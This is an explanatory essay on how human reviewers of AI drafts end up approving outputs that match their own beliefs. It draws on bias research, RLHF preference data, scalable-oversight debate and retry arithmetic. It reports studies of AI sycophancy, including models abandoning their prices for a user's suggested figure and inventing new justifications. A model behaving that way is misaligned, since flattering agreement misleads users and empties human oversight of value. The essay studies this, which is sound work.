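# When human review selects for outputs that match the reviewer's prior beliefs

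## The review loop and the terms needed to describe it

Many organisations let an AI system draft reports, forecasts or analyses but require a person, the reviewer, to approve each draft before anyone relies on it. The reviewer can accept the draft, reject it or send it back with a new request. This review is meant to catch the AI's mistakes. But a reviewer who accepts the drafts that match their own view and sends back the others ends up approving that view, including any mistakes in it, and colleagues will assume the result has passed an independent check.

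Suppose a manager at a furniture company expects demand for office chairs to recover next year and asks an AI system to assess the market. The first answer is that demand will stay flat. The manager finds this too gloomy and asks for more weight on long-term trends, but the forecast is still flat. The manager then asks the system to concentrate on the premium segment, and the results are mixed. Finally, the manager writes that most people in the trade expect a recovery and that the assessment should reflect this, and the fourth answer is that demand will recover. Nobody has lied, and each request was fairly reasonable. The manager approves the fourth answer and it goes to the board as an AI assessment reviewed by a senior person, but the board never sees the first three.

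### The steps of the loop

The manager went round the same cycle four times. This cycle is the review loop:

1. The reviewer writes a request.
2. The AI system produces an output.
3. The reviewer compares the output with their prior belief, meaning what they thought the right answer was before they saw it.
4. The reviewer accepts the output, which ends the loop, or rewords the request and starts again.

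A careful reviewer also checks the output against external evidence, such as sales figures or the documents the AI cited. Selection for agreement happens when the reviewer accepts outputs because they match a prior belief, whether or not they are correct. Much of the harm comes from the stopping rule. The manager didn't fix the number of attempts in advance and stopped when the expected answer arrived, so each further attempt gave that answer another chance to appear.

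The reviewer's belief can also enter before there is any output to judge. In *When AI Amplifies the Biases of Its Users*, Chang and Grant (2026) describe user biases that arise before, during and after prompting. The trade publication TechTarget points out that a request to explain why selling a division is correct already contains its conclusion. It also reports that in the AI Security Institute's study *Ask Don't Tell*, models showed almost no undue agreement when users put a claim as a question, and 24 percentage points more when users stated the same claim as fact. The manager's last request was also phrased as a statement, and the study found that the gap widened as users sounded more certain.

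The experiment closest to the manager's story is about pricing a T-shirt. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, gave two small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, a brief with unit costs, target margins and competitors' price ranges, and asked each for a launch price. Before any challenge, the models' median prices were $65 and $58 respectively. The researchers then asked "Are you sure?" and mentioned a different price, attributed to sources ranging from an intern to McKinsey. When the suggested price was within about 20% of the model's usual price, Claude switched to exactly that figure in 97 to 100% of runs after this one challenge, and GPT did so in 26 to 66%.

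Claude also changed its reasons along with its price. In one run it moved from $48 to $160 at an intern's suggestion and justified the new price by classing the shirt as a luxury good, although the brief placed it one tier below. The researchers had picked $160 as a price the brief could not support. Claude adopted it in 13% of runs after one challenge and in 83% after up to five; GPT never did. Neither model ever accepted $1,000. The test covered only one product and two small models, and every challenge named the wanted price, whereas a manager may complain without naming one. Still, Cohen and Hage-Youssef have good grounds to warn that managers may mistake an answer revised this way for an independent second opinion.

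### What a review is supposed to add

A second opinion is useful because the second person tends to make different mistakes from the first. Hospitals apply this to medicines through independent double checks. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes these as two people checking the same work separately, with neither knowing the other's result. Someone who both prepares a medicine and checks it will probably see what they expect to see. In one comparison ECRI cites, a single check caught 54% of wrong vials and a double check caught all of them. For errors in doses based on body weight, a single check caught 9% and a double check caught 33%.

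The opposite of an independent check is a primed one, in which one person suggests to the other what the check should find. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* warns that a primed checker may miss an error through confirmation bias. It adds that most studies of double checking did not separate primed checks from independent ones, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from independence. Simple arithmetic still gives a reason to expect some benefit.

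Suppose the manager and the AI each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on about 64 questions (80% of 80) and both wrong on about 4 (20% of 20). They will agree on about 68 questions, and about 94% of those shared answers will be right, so agreement gives the board more reason to trust an answer. If the AI's final answer instead always follows the manager's belief, the two agree on all 100 questions and are right on 80, the same as the manager alone. The board cannot tell these situations apart, because in both it receives an AI assessment with a manager's signature.

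### Which bias spoils which decision

Four terms describe how a review goes wrong. Three of them concern the reviewer and one concerns the model.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour and remember evidence that supports existing beliefs. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms, lists four conditions that strengthen it: a firm earlier commitment to the belief, ambiguous evidence, a seemingly credible source, and a personal wish for one conclusion. Market forecasts are ambiguous almost by nature, and a manager who has already promised the board a recovery would meet the other conditions too.

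People show selective adherence when they follow advice more often if it fits their existing beliefs or stereotypes. For example, an official might act on a forecast of poor performance for a teacher from a minority the official thinks badly of, but ignore the same forecast for other teachers. Because the term describes behavior, a researcher can measure selective adherence by counting decisions, without knowing what the official was thinking.

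Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in aviation and, with AI systems, in medical diagnosis. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, a task where few would have a prior belief. People who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures stand. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation.

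Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse the user's view when that view is factually wrong. It changes the output before the reviewer judges it.

The table sorts the 100 questions from the independent case by whether the output was right and whether the reviewer agreed with it beforehand.

| | Reviewer's prior belief agrees with the output | Reviewer's prior belief disagrees with the output |
|---|---|---|
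| **Output right** | 64 questions. Accepting is correct, and none of the four biases spoils the decision. | 16 questions. Confirmation bias and selective adherence push the reviewer to reject a right answer. |
| **Output wrong** | 4 questions. Confirmation bias, selective adherence and automation bias all push the reviewer to accept a wrong answer. Sycophancy adds questions to this cell. | 16 questions. Automation bias pushes the reviewer to give up a belief that was right. |

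Confirmation bias leads the reviewer to reject the 16 wrong outputs that contradict their beliefs. These rejections are correct but made for a poor reason. The effect is deceptive because a reviewer can build up a respectable record of caught errors without examining much.

When an output contradicts a reviewer's beliefs, automation bias pushes them to accept it and confirmation bias pushes them to reject it, so a safeguard against one bias can make the other worse. Under the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee high-risk AI systems are expected to stay aware of automation bias and be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. These powers are sensible for someone who trusts machines too much, but they are also the ones the manager used.

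When the reviewer is wrong and the AI's first answer is right, a sycophantic revision replaces that answer with a wrong one that matches the reviewer's belief, which moves the question to a different cell. If this happened every time, the number of wrong answers the reviewer is disposed to accept would rise from 4 to 20, and the reviewer would lose the 16 right answers that could have corrected their beliefs.

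That is the extreme case, and there is good evidence that sycophancy alone need not lead there. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people each worked through ten decision tasks from a pool of 30, such as forecasting the stock market and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was plainly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's leaning. Yet the conversations moved people away from their leanings on average, and accuracy on tasks with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers asked to predict the results expected the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave enough useful information to outweigh its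 flattery. However, these participants made their own decisions after the conversation, and none of them needed a particular answer from the AI before moving on, whereas the manager did and threw away three answers to get it.

### Approvals that train models

Selection for agreement can affect more than the document on the manager's desk, because developers also use human approval to train models. They show raters two or more responses to the same request and record which one each rater chooses, producing preference data. They then train a reward model to predict which response raters will prefer, and train the language model to produce responses that score well on those predictions. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater who picks the response that fits their own view is doing what the manager did at the third step, but the rater's choice may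 shape the answers other people receive. The lean towards agreement in such data seems modest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined 18,060 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of them and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties.

Raters face a harder task when the model knows more than they do. Methods for supervising such models are called scalable oversight. In one of them, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a weaker but trusted judge evaluates the output of a stronger, untrusted model. Ideally, the judge would start with no opinion on the answer and would not know which answer the model favours. Real judges rarely meet either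 condition, and many will assume the model is competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. A judge who cannot verify an answer directly has little to rely on except such assumptions, so prior beliefs probably influence judgments most where oversight is hardest.

### When agreement is a good sign

Prior beliefs can help a reviewer. Someone who has sold office chairs for twenty years knows things about the market that aren't in any document the AI has read, and a forecast that contradicts all of that knowledge deserves a second look. Recchia and colleagues found some evidence that such knowledge helps when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who questioned a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely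 to answer correctly. This suggests that some of the gain came from people answering from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage from prior knowledge to shrink as models come to know more of what people know.

A model is not always wrong to change its answer, either. If the manager's remark about the trade was true, it was evidence, and a good adviser would have taken it into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to the user as one case of the general process by which models revise their answers in light of new information. On that view, training a model to resist its users risks making it ignore what they know. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test that requires three conditions: the user signals a view, the response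 shifts towards it, and the shift weakens the response's grounding in evidence or leaves out a correction that was due. The manager's fourth answer meets the first two. Whether it meets the third depends on facts about the chair market that the conversation cannot establish.

A longer record of the manager's decisions would not necessarily settle it either. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose the user mistakes one failure in three for a success. An option that succeeds 40% of the time then looks like one that succeeds 60% of the time, and the user makes the same choices as someone who sees results accurately and faces an option with a true success rate of 60%. The paper proves that no method based on the choices alone can tell these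 two people apart better than guessing. The proof covers fixed distortions like this one. Confirmation bias grows with the strength of the belief, and whether an observer could detect it from choices alone remains an open question. An observer who can intervene can test for it by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will eventually abandon the option, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias will keep choosing it.

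## How a prior belief affects the judgment of a single output

When the furniture manager read the first forecast, they had to judge how good it was as well as whether they agreed with it. Psychologists have studied how well people keep these two judgments apart since the 1970s. They usually write two versions of a study that use the same method but reach opposite conclusions, then ask people with known opinions on the topic how sound the work is. If readers judged only the quality of the work, they would rate both versions the same.

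### The same methods with different results

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which design came with which result. Students saw each study's result first, then the details and critics' objections, and rated each study from −8 to 8.

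When rating how well the studies were conducted, supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed a similar gap.

The students also reported how their own views had changed. After seeing only the result of the unwelcome study, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 0.7 points against it. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour. The details and criticisms seem to have given them reasons to dismiss a result that had at first shifted their views. AI reports often list their own limitations, and a reviewer who dislikes a report's conclusion could use that list to dismiss it.

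For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 referees of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology, and 67 replied. The manuscript was about whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists generally denied that it does. Every referee read the same introduction and methods, but the results differed. In one version, they supported the behaviourist view. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves so that the results contradicted it.

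Referees rated the methods 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results were welcome, 2.4 when they were unwelcome, and 3.4 when no results were shown. They typically recommended accepting the version with welcome results with moderate revisions, and rejecting the version with unwelcome results or requiring major changes.

The manuscript also contained an accidental error. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the 12 referees who saw welcome results, 3 pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome results. Of the 14 who saw no results, 5 pointed it out, but they had fewer clues because their copy lacked the results table, which listed twelve children. Unwelcome results apparently made referees read more carefully.

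These groups were small, and the difference in the marks for methods only just reached statistical significance. Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs from their link to the journal. He had no comparison group of anti-behaviourists, who might have found the second version weaker too.

*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes a 1993 study in which Koehler wrote to scientists from two opposed camps, 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics. About a third replied. Each respondent evaluated an invented experiment on extrasensory perception. Koehler varied the experiment's result and its quality, for example whether the judges were blind. Both camps rated the experiment more highly when they agreed with its result. The skeptics did so somewhat more, though this difference was only marginally significant. In their written comments, respondents criticised the careful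 experiments about as often as the careless ones, so the comments alone gave little indication of which experiments were sound.

Reviewers can favour a type of result even when they take no side in a dispute. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive one higher marks for methods. The true effect may be smaller than such trials suggest. Discover describes a later preregistered field experiment and notes that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects than it did.

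### Extra scrutiny for unwelcome conclusions

Mahoney's referees might have marked down the unwelcome paper simply because they disliked it, or because they had searched it harder for faults. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments on this question. Edwards and Smith proposed that people search their memory for material to refute an argument against their beliefs, but mostly take a welcome argument at face value. If so, unwelcome arguments should take longer to read and prompt more thoughts, most of them objections.

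In the first experiment, 54 students who had stated their beliefs four to six weeks earlier read 14 short arguments on seven issues, such as abortion and corporal punishment. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. The students were instructed to rate how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whatever they thought of the conclusion. On five of the seven issues, they spent longer reading arguments whose conclusions they disagreed with, and rated them about half as strong as arguments whose conclusions they agreed with. The students then had three minutes to write down their thoughts on a conclusion, and those who disagreed with it wrote mostly objections.

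The effect did not appear for the other two issues, the death penalty for minors and random alcohol checks on drivers. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these issues. The correlation between belief and judged strength was also in the predicted direction among students with moderate views, so the bias does not depend on extreme opinions.

The second experiment tested whether knowledge could explain the difference, using 85 students with similar scores on a test of facts about the death penalty. Those who disagreed with an argument still produced more thoughts about it than those who agreed, 5.2 on average against 3.5. Students with strong feelings on the subject wrote more objections, but many of these restated a point they had already made. A reviewer with strong feelings may therefore find fewer separate faults than the length of their list suggests.

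Koehler reached a slightly different view after an experiment with graduate students in science, concluding that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with its result, and become sceptical only when they do not. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, the difference in ratings did not come from harsh criticism of unwelcome studies. Both accounts predict that a welcome output gets the lighter check, which is more likely to miss a mistake the reviewer shares.

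It isn't clear that expertise helps. A conference poster by Doebel and Hassani (2023), *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, reported that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates. But *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, a survey of researchers reading ambiguous graphs, found that prior beliefs had less effect on the most experienced biologists. Those biologists still relied on statistical significance as a shortcut, so experience may have replaced one source of error with another.

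### What replications confirm and what they don't

The death penalty experiment is also famous for finding that, after reading both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed. If mixed evidence does have this effect, showing a biased reviewer a contrary output would strengthen the reviewer's prior belief.

This second finding has not held up well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the original procedure with 118 people online and found a similar gap in ratings. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.2 points better conducted than the one that didn't, compared with 3.1 in 1979. The gap for opponents was 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 in 1979. Participants again reported that their views had become more extreme.

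Guess and Coppock argue that these reports are misleading because everyone in the original experiment saw the same mixture of evidence and there was no control group. They therefore randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Guess and Coppock add that no replication has found the two sides moving further apart when it measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed.

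Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, but the polarization they observed on capital punishment was in the attitude change people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people do truly shift from a moderate to an extreme position after mixed evidence, but infrequently. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* describes five experiments, with more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues, in which no factual correction strengthened the belief it was meant to correct.

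The finding that people rate a study higher when it supports their prior belief is robust. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* tested this with about 660 people, using studies on whether violent video games cause aggression. People who believed they do rated the quality of a study that found an effect at 4.7 and one that found no effect at 3.2. Skeptics rated them at 3.4 and 4.2, respectively.

People can therefore call a study poor and still learn something from it. McDiarmid's (2021) dissertation found that 1,096 psychologists who saw the results of replication studies changed their beliefs substantially, but less than the evidence warranted. This is fairly encouraging for review, because a contrary output will probably move a reviewer's belief a little in the right direction even if the reviewer rejects it.

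### Why trusting a source that agrees can be rational

There is a serious case that much of this influence of prior beliefs is sensible. The same evidence should not lead everyone to the same conclusion, because people start with different beliefs. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* makes this point about medical treatments, where the same trial result can justify accepting a plausible treatment and doubting an implausible one. If a result is ten times likelier when the treatment works than when it doesn't, it raises a 50% belief in the treatment to 91%, but a 1% belief to only 9%.

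*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) extends that argument from belief in the conclusion to judgments of the source's quality. Someone unsure of a source's quality should rate it more highly when its reports match what they already expect, because they think they know the truth and a good source is more likely than a poor one to report it.

An example shows how large the effect can be. A reviewer who is 80% sure that a claim is true consults a source for the first time. The source is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such claims if the reviewer's confidence is well founded, so that 800 of the claims are true.

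| | Source agrees with reviewer | Source disagrees with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Good source, reviewer right** | 360 | 40 |
| **Good source, reviewer wrong** | 10 | 90 |
| **Poor source, reviewer right** | 200 | 200 |
| **Poor source, reviewer wrong** | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | 620 | 380 |

The source agrees with the reviewer in 620 of the 1,000 cases, and it is good in 370 of those. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the source is good from 50% to about 60%, while disagreement lowers it to 34% (130 of 380). Two people with opposite beliefs would reach opposite verdicts on the same source, as the supporters and opponents of the death penalty did, and neither would be making a mistake in reasoning.

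The reviewer's belief in the claim also changes, rising to 90% (560 of 620) after agreement and falling to 63% (240 of 380) after disagreement. A rational reviewer can therefore think worse of a source for disagreeing and still move towards what it reported, much as people did in Guess and Coppock's experiments.

The economists Benoît and Dubra argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016) that even people who evaluate mixed evidence without bias can become more polarized. Edwards and Smith partly defend the extra scrutiny. Looking for a flaw takes effort, and the search is more likely to succeed when the conclusion seems improbable. For example, scientists recheck their equipment when an experiment contradicts a well-established principle.

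This defence works best when the reader cannot see how good the evidence is. A newspaper's reporting methods are mostly hidden, so its record of plausible stories is useful information. Mahoney's referees could read the methods, although they could still have suspected flaws that the manuscript left out. Edwards and Smith's students had even less to guess at, since each argument was two sentences long and they only had to say whether one followed from the other. Their belief in the conclusion was irrelevant to that task. The rational account explains why they read unwelcome arguments more slowly, but it does not justify rating those arguments lower.

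### Where the defence breaks down

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who is 80% sure is right 80% of the time. Suppose the reviewer feels 99% sure but is still right only 80% of the time. When the source disagrees, this reviewer will think there is only an 18% chance that it is good and will remain 98% sure of the claim, although the correct figures are still 34% and 63%. An overconfident reviewer can therefore apply the rules of probability correctly and learn almost nothing. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* treats favouring familiar claims as sensible when the belief rests on plenty of reliable evidence, and contrasts this with readers who defend a belief because it makes them feel good or is part of their identity.

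Even a well-calibrated reviewer is sometimes wrong, and in those cases the rule for judging sources favours the worse ones. In the table, the reviewer is wrong about 200 claims. The source agrees with the reviewer on 60 of these and is good in only 10 of those cases, whereas it is good in 90 of the 140 cases where it disagrees. The reviewer will still rate the agreeing sources more highly. Doing so is correct on average across all 1,000 claims, but an organisation seeks a second opinion mainly because of the 200 that the reviewer gets wrong.

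Having to accept or reject each output makes this worse. After a disagreement, the rational reviewer is still 63% sure of their original view. If they must choose on the spot, they will reject the output every time, including the 140 times it was right. All the outputs they approve will match their prior belief, as if they had never weighed the evidence. The fall from 80% to 63% should prompt more checking, but an approval form has no place to record it. A reviewer who asks for retries until they get an answer they like, and then stops checking, adds a further error.

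A subtler mistake is to use the same disagreement twice. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this pre-screening. A pre-screener uses a report to judge how credible the source is, then uses that judgment to decide how much weight to give the same report. In the example, the reviewer sees the source disagree and lowers their estimate of the chance that the source is good to 34%. They then weigh the report as if 34% had been their estimate before the source disagreed, and end up about 70% sure of the claim. The correct figure is 63%, which already accounts for the chance that the source is poor.

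The seven-point error accumulates. Suppose the reviewer hears from two such sources, one agreeing and one disagreeing. The reports should cancel out and leave the reviewer still 80% sure. A pre-screener who judges both sources against the reviewer's original belief ends up about 87% sure. Someone who started at 20% would end up at about 13%, so the two would move apart after hearing the same evidence. Experiments that measure attitudes directly rarely find this divergence, so people probably make the mistake less consistently than in the model.

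Colleagues who rely on the approval can also count the source's agreement with the reviewer twice. Suppose the source agrees, and the reviewer tells the board that the claim is true and that the source's analysis is sound. The board may take the second statement as a separate finding that the source is good. It would then be 97% sure of the claim, since good sources that agree with the reviewer are right 360 times out of 370. But if the reviewer judged the analysis sound only because it matched the reviewer's own belief, the board learns nothing new from that judgment and should be 90% sure.

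Reports of faults can mislead in the same way. Every manuscript in Mahoney's experiment contained the same impossible number of children, but an editor who saw only the referees' reports would have concluded that the error was almost three times as common in papers with unwelcome results. Each referee may have had a good reason to search some papers harder than others, but the editor could correct for this only by knowing the referees' prior beliefs.

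All of this assumes that the source reports what it finds. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that because readers reasonably trust sources that agree with them, news firms have a reason to slant their reports towards what customers already believe. In their model, this can leave everyone worse off, including the customers. A sycophantic AI system affects a reviewer in the same way. If the system always matches the reviewer's belief, its agreement is no evidence that the belief is true, but a reviewer who did not know this would still raise their confidence from 80% to 90% and think better of the system. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slant when customers get independent evidence about what is true. For the manager, that would mean comparing earlier forecasts with actual chair sales.

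An approval should carry more weight when the reviewer expected a different answer. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a scientific result that supports a theory should likewise count for more when it comes from researchers who doubted that theory. If the manager had expected a recovery and still approved the forecast of flat demand, the board could at least rule out that the manager approved it because it matched that expectation. To do so, the board would need to know what the manager had expected before seeing the forecast.

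## What repeated retries do to accuracy

The board would also need to know how many forecasts the manager threw away. A reviewer who keeps asking until an output matches their prior belief will eventually approve answers that are no more accurate than that belief. A short calculation shows how quickly this happens and why one retry can be worth making.

### Accuracy with two possible answers

Suppose an AI system answers questions with two possible answers, such as whether demand for chairs will recover. The AI is right with probability *a* on each try. The tries are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. The reviewer's prior belief is right with probability *h*, independently of the AI. The reviewer accepts the first output that matches this belief, or the last of *n* tries if none does.

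When the reviewer is right, the final answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake on every try, which has probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. When the reviewer is wrong, the final answer is right only if the AI is right on every try, which has probability *a*ⁿ. The accuracy of the final answers is therefore:

*h*[1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ] + (1 − *h*)*a*ⁿ

The table gives the results for an AI that is right 80% of the time and a reviewer who is right 60% of the time.

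| Tries allowed | Accuracy when the reviewer is right | Accuracy when the reviewer is wrong | Overall accuracy | Chance that a matching answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 64.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 69.0% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 10.7% | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

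Allowing one retry adds 3.2 points, a second retry takes them away again, and accuracy then sinks towards the reviewer's own 60%.

Accuracy rises after the first retry and falls after the second because the first corrects most of the wrong outputs that contradict the reviewer, leaving few for the second to correct. Out of 100 questions, the first output contradicts the reviewer on 44. The reviewer is right on 12 of these and the AI is right on 32. A retry corrects 80% of the 12 wrong outputs (9.6) and spoils 20% of the 32 right ones (6.4), for a net gain of 3.2. That leaves 2.4 wrong outputs and 25.6 right ones that still contradict the reviewer. A second retry corrects 1.9 and spoils 5.1, for a net loss of 3.2 that cancels the gain.

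Allowing one retry changes accuracy by *a*(1 − *a*)(2*h* − 1), which is positive exactly when *h* is more than one half. The AI's accuracy affects the size of the change but not its direction. A retry can correct an answer only if the AI is wrong and then right, and can spoil one only if the AI is right and then wrong. These two sequences are equally likely, so the direction depends only on whether the reviewer is right more often than not.

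When the AI is right more than half the time, each later retry improves accuracy only if the reviewer meets a higher standard of accuracy. A second retry helps only when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a third retry helps only when the reviewer is right more than 94% of the time. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time therefore does best with three tries (the first attempt and two retries), which give 94.4% accuracy. Unlimited tries lower it to 90%.

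The reviewer could get more accurate results from the same outputs by taking the majority answer. If the tries are independent, that answer is right 89.6% of the time with three tries and 94.2% with five, compared with 80.0% and 73.1% when the reviewer keeps the output that matches their belief. The loss in accuracy therefore comes from how the reviewer chooses among the answers, not from asking several times.

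### What an approval is worth to the board

Suppose the board sees an AI answer that matches the reviewer's belief and assumes it was the AI's first output. Out of 100 questions, the reviewer and the first output are both right on 48 and both wrong on 8, so a match would justify 85.7% confidence (48 out of 56) that the answer is right.

With unlimited retries, an output is certain to match the reviewer's belief eventually, whether that belief is right or wrong. Approval then adds nothing to what the board already knew about the reviewer, and justifies only 60% confidence in the answer. The board overestimates the chance that the answer is right by almost 26 percentage points, even though every document it receives is genuine.

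A board that knew how many tries the reviewer had made would draw a different conclusion. A match on the second try deserves 60% confidence, because one output for the belief and one against it cancel out. A match on the third try deserves 27%, and a match on the fourth only 9%, because the AI has contradicted the reviewer three times. The manager's forecasts were less clear-cut, since one was mixed and the requests changed along the way. Still, a board that saw all four would hardly have seen them as support for a recovery.

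### Retrying until a test is passed

Programmers face a similar problem when they ask a model for code until a version passes their tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used each task's ordinary tests to decide which programs to accept, then ran a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited tries, some weaker models could not match the accuracy that GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached on its first try.

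The researchers also scored each accepted program, giving one point for a correct program and a penalty for a wrong one. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they examined, even though the score deducted nothing for extra tries. Programs for easy tasks pass within a few tries, which leaves the hard tasks, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be faulty. For some models, though, the share of faulty programs rose only slowly.

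*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, proves a related result about answers that pass only after many tries. For example, suppose a test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 5% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, about 83% of them are. A long run of failures suggests that the model is weak at the task, so the eventual pass deserves less trust. Human experts also rechecked accepted answers for the paper, and found a higher share of false ones where the model had needed more tries.

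Retrying is safe when a wrong answer can never pass. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. A user can keep requesting new proofs and trust the first one that passes. The tests in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments were weaker because wrong programs could pass, but they had no tendency to reject right ones. A mistaken reviewer is worse than either kind of test, because they reject every right answer and accept the wrong one they already believe.

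### Errors that recur on every try

The calculation assumed that each try is an independent chance to be right or wrong. At the other extreme, an AI system might give the same answer to a question however often the reviewer asks. Accuracy would then stay at 80% regardless of retries. A matching answer would still be 85.7% likely to be right, because the reviewer could not have produced the match by asking again. If half the questions always got the same answer and half had independent tries, accuracy would be 81.6% with two tries and 72.1% with ten, and would approach 70% as the number of tries grew.

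Real models fall between these extremes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate course, who each asked a model their assigned questions 50 times. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of them. For 28% of the questions, everyone who tried them got a confidently wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts. A majority vote will not remove errors like these, so the 89.6% above is optimistic.

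The answer key may have been wrong for some questions, and Ding's main test did not include models trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller check on three Claude models found that the largest was the most consistent but not the most accurate.

If a model repeats the correct answer on every retry, a reviewer who expects a wrong answer never gets one to accept, which gives some protection against the reviewer's mistake. Rewording the question can remove that protection. When Ding only shuffled the order of the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same for just 56% of the 48 questions tested.

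*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, asking each problem five times with the setting that minimises randomness. On average, a model changed its answer less than once over the five repeats. Adding an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points but left the answers about as stable as before. A reviewer who adds a misleading detail and then repeats the request to be safe may therefore get the same wrong answer each time. Models that reason before answering changed their answers more when the passage misled them, so for these models the assumption that each retry is a fresh attempt may be closer to the truth.

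Retrying with a different AI system is less independent than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, when about 5 would be expected by chance. Contradictions from both models are therefore weaker evidence against the reviewer than two independent contradictions would be. If the second model agrees with the reviewer after the first did not, the reviewer is still choosing between two conflicting answers.

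### Questions with many possible answers

When there are only two possible answers, every wrong output from the AI matches a mistaken reviewer's belief. With more possible answers, a wrong output will often differ from what the mistaken reviewer believes. If there are five possible answers and the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong ones, each try has only a 5% chance of matching a mistaken reviewer's belief, compared with 20% when there are two answers.

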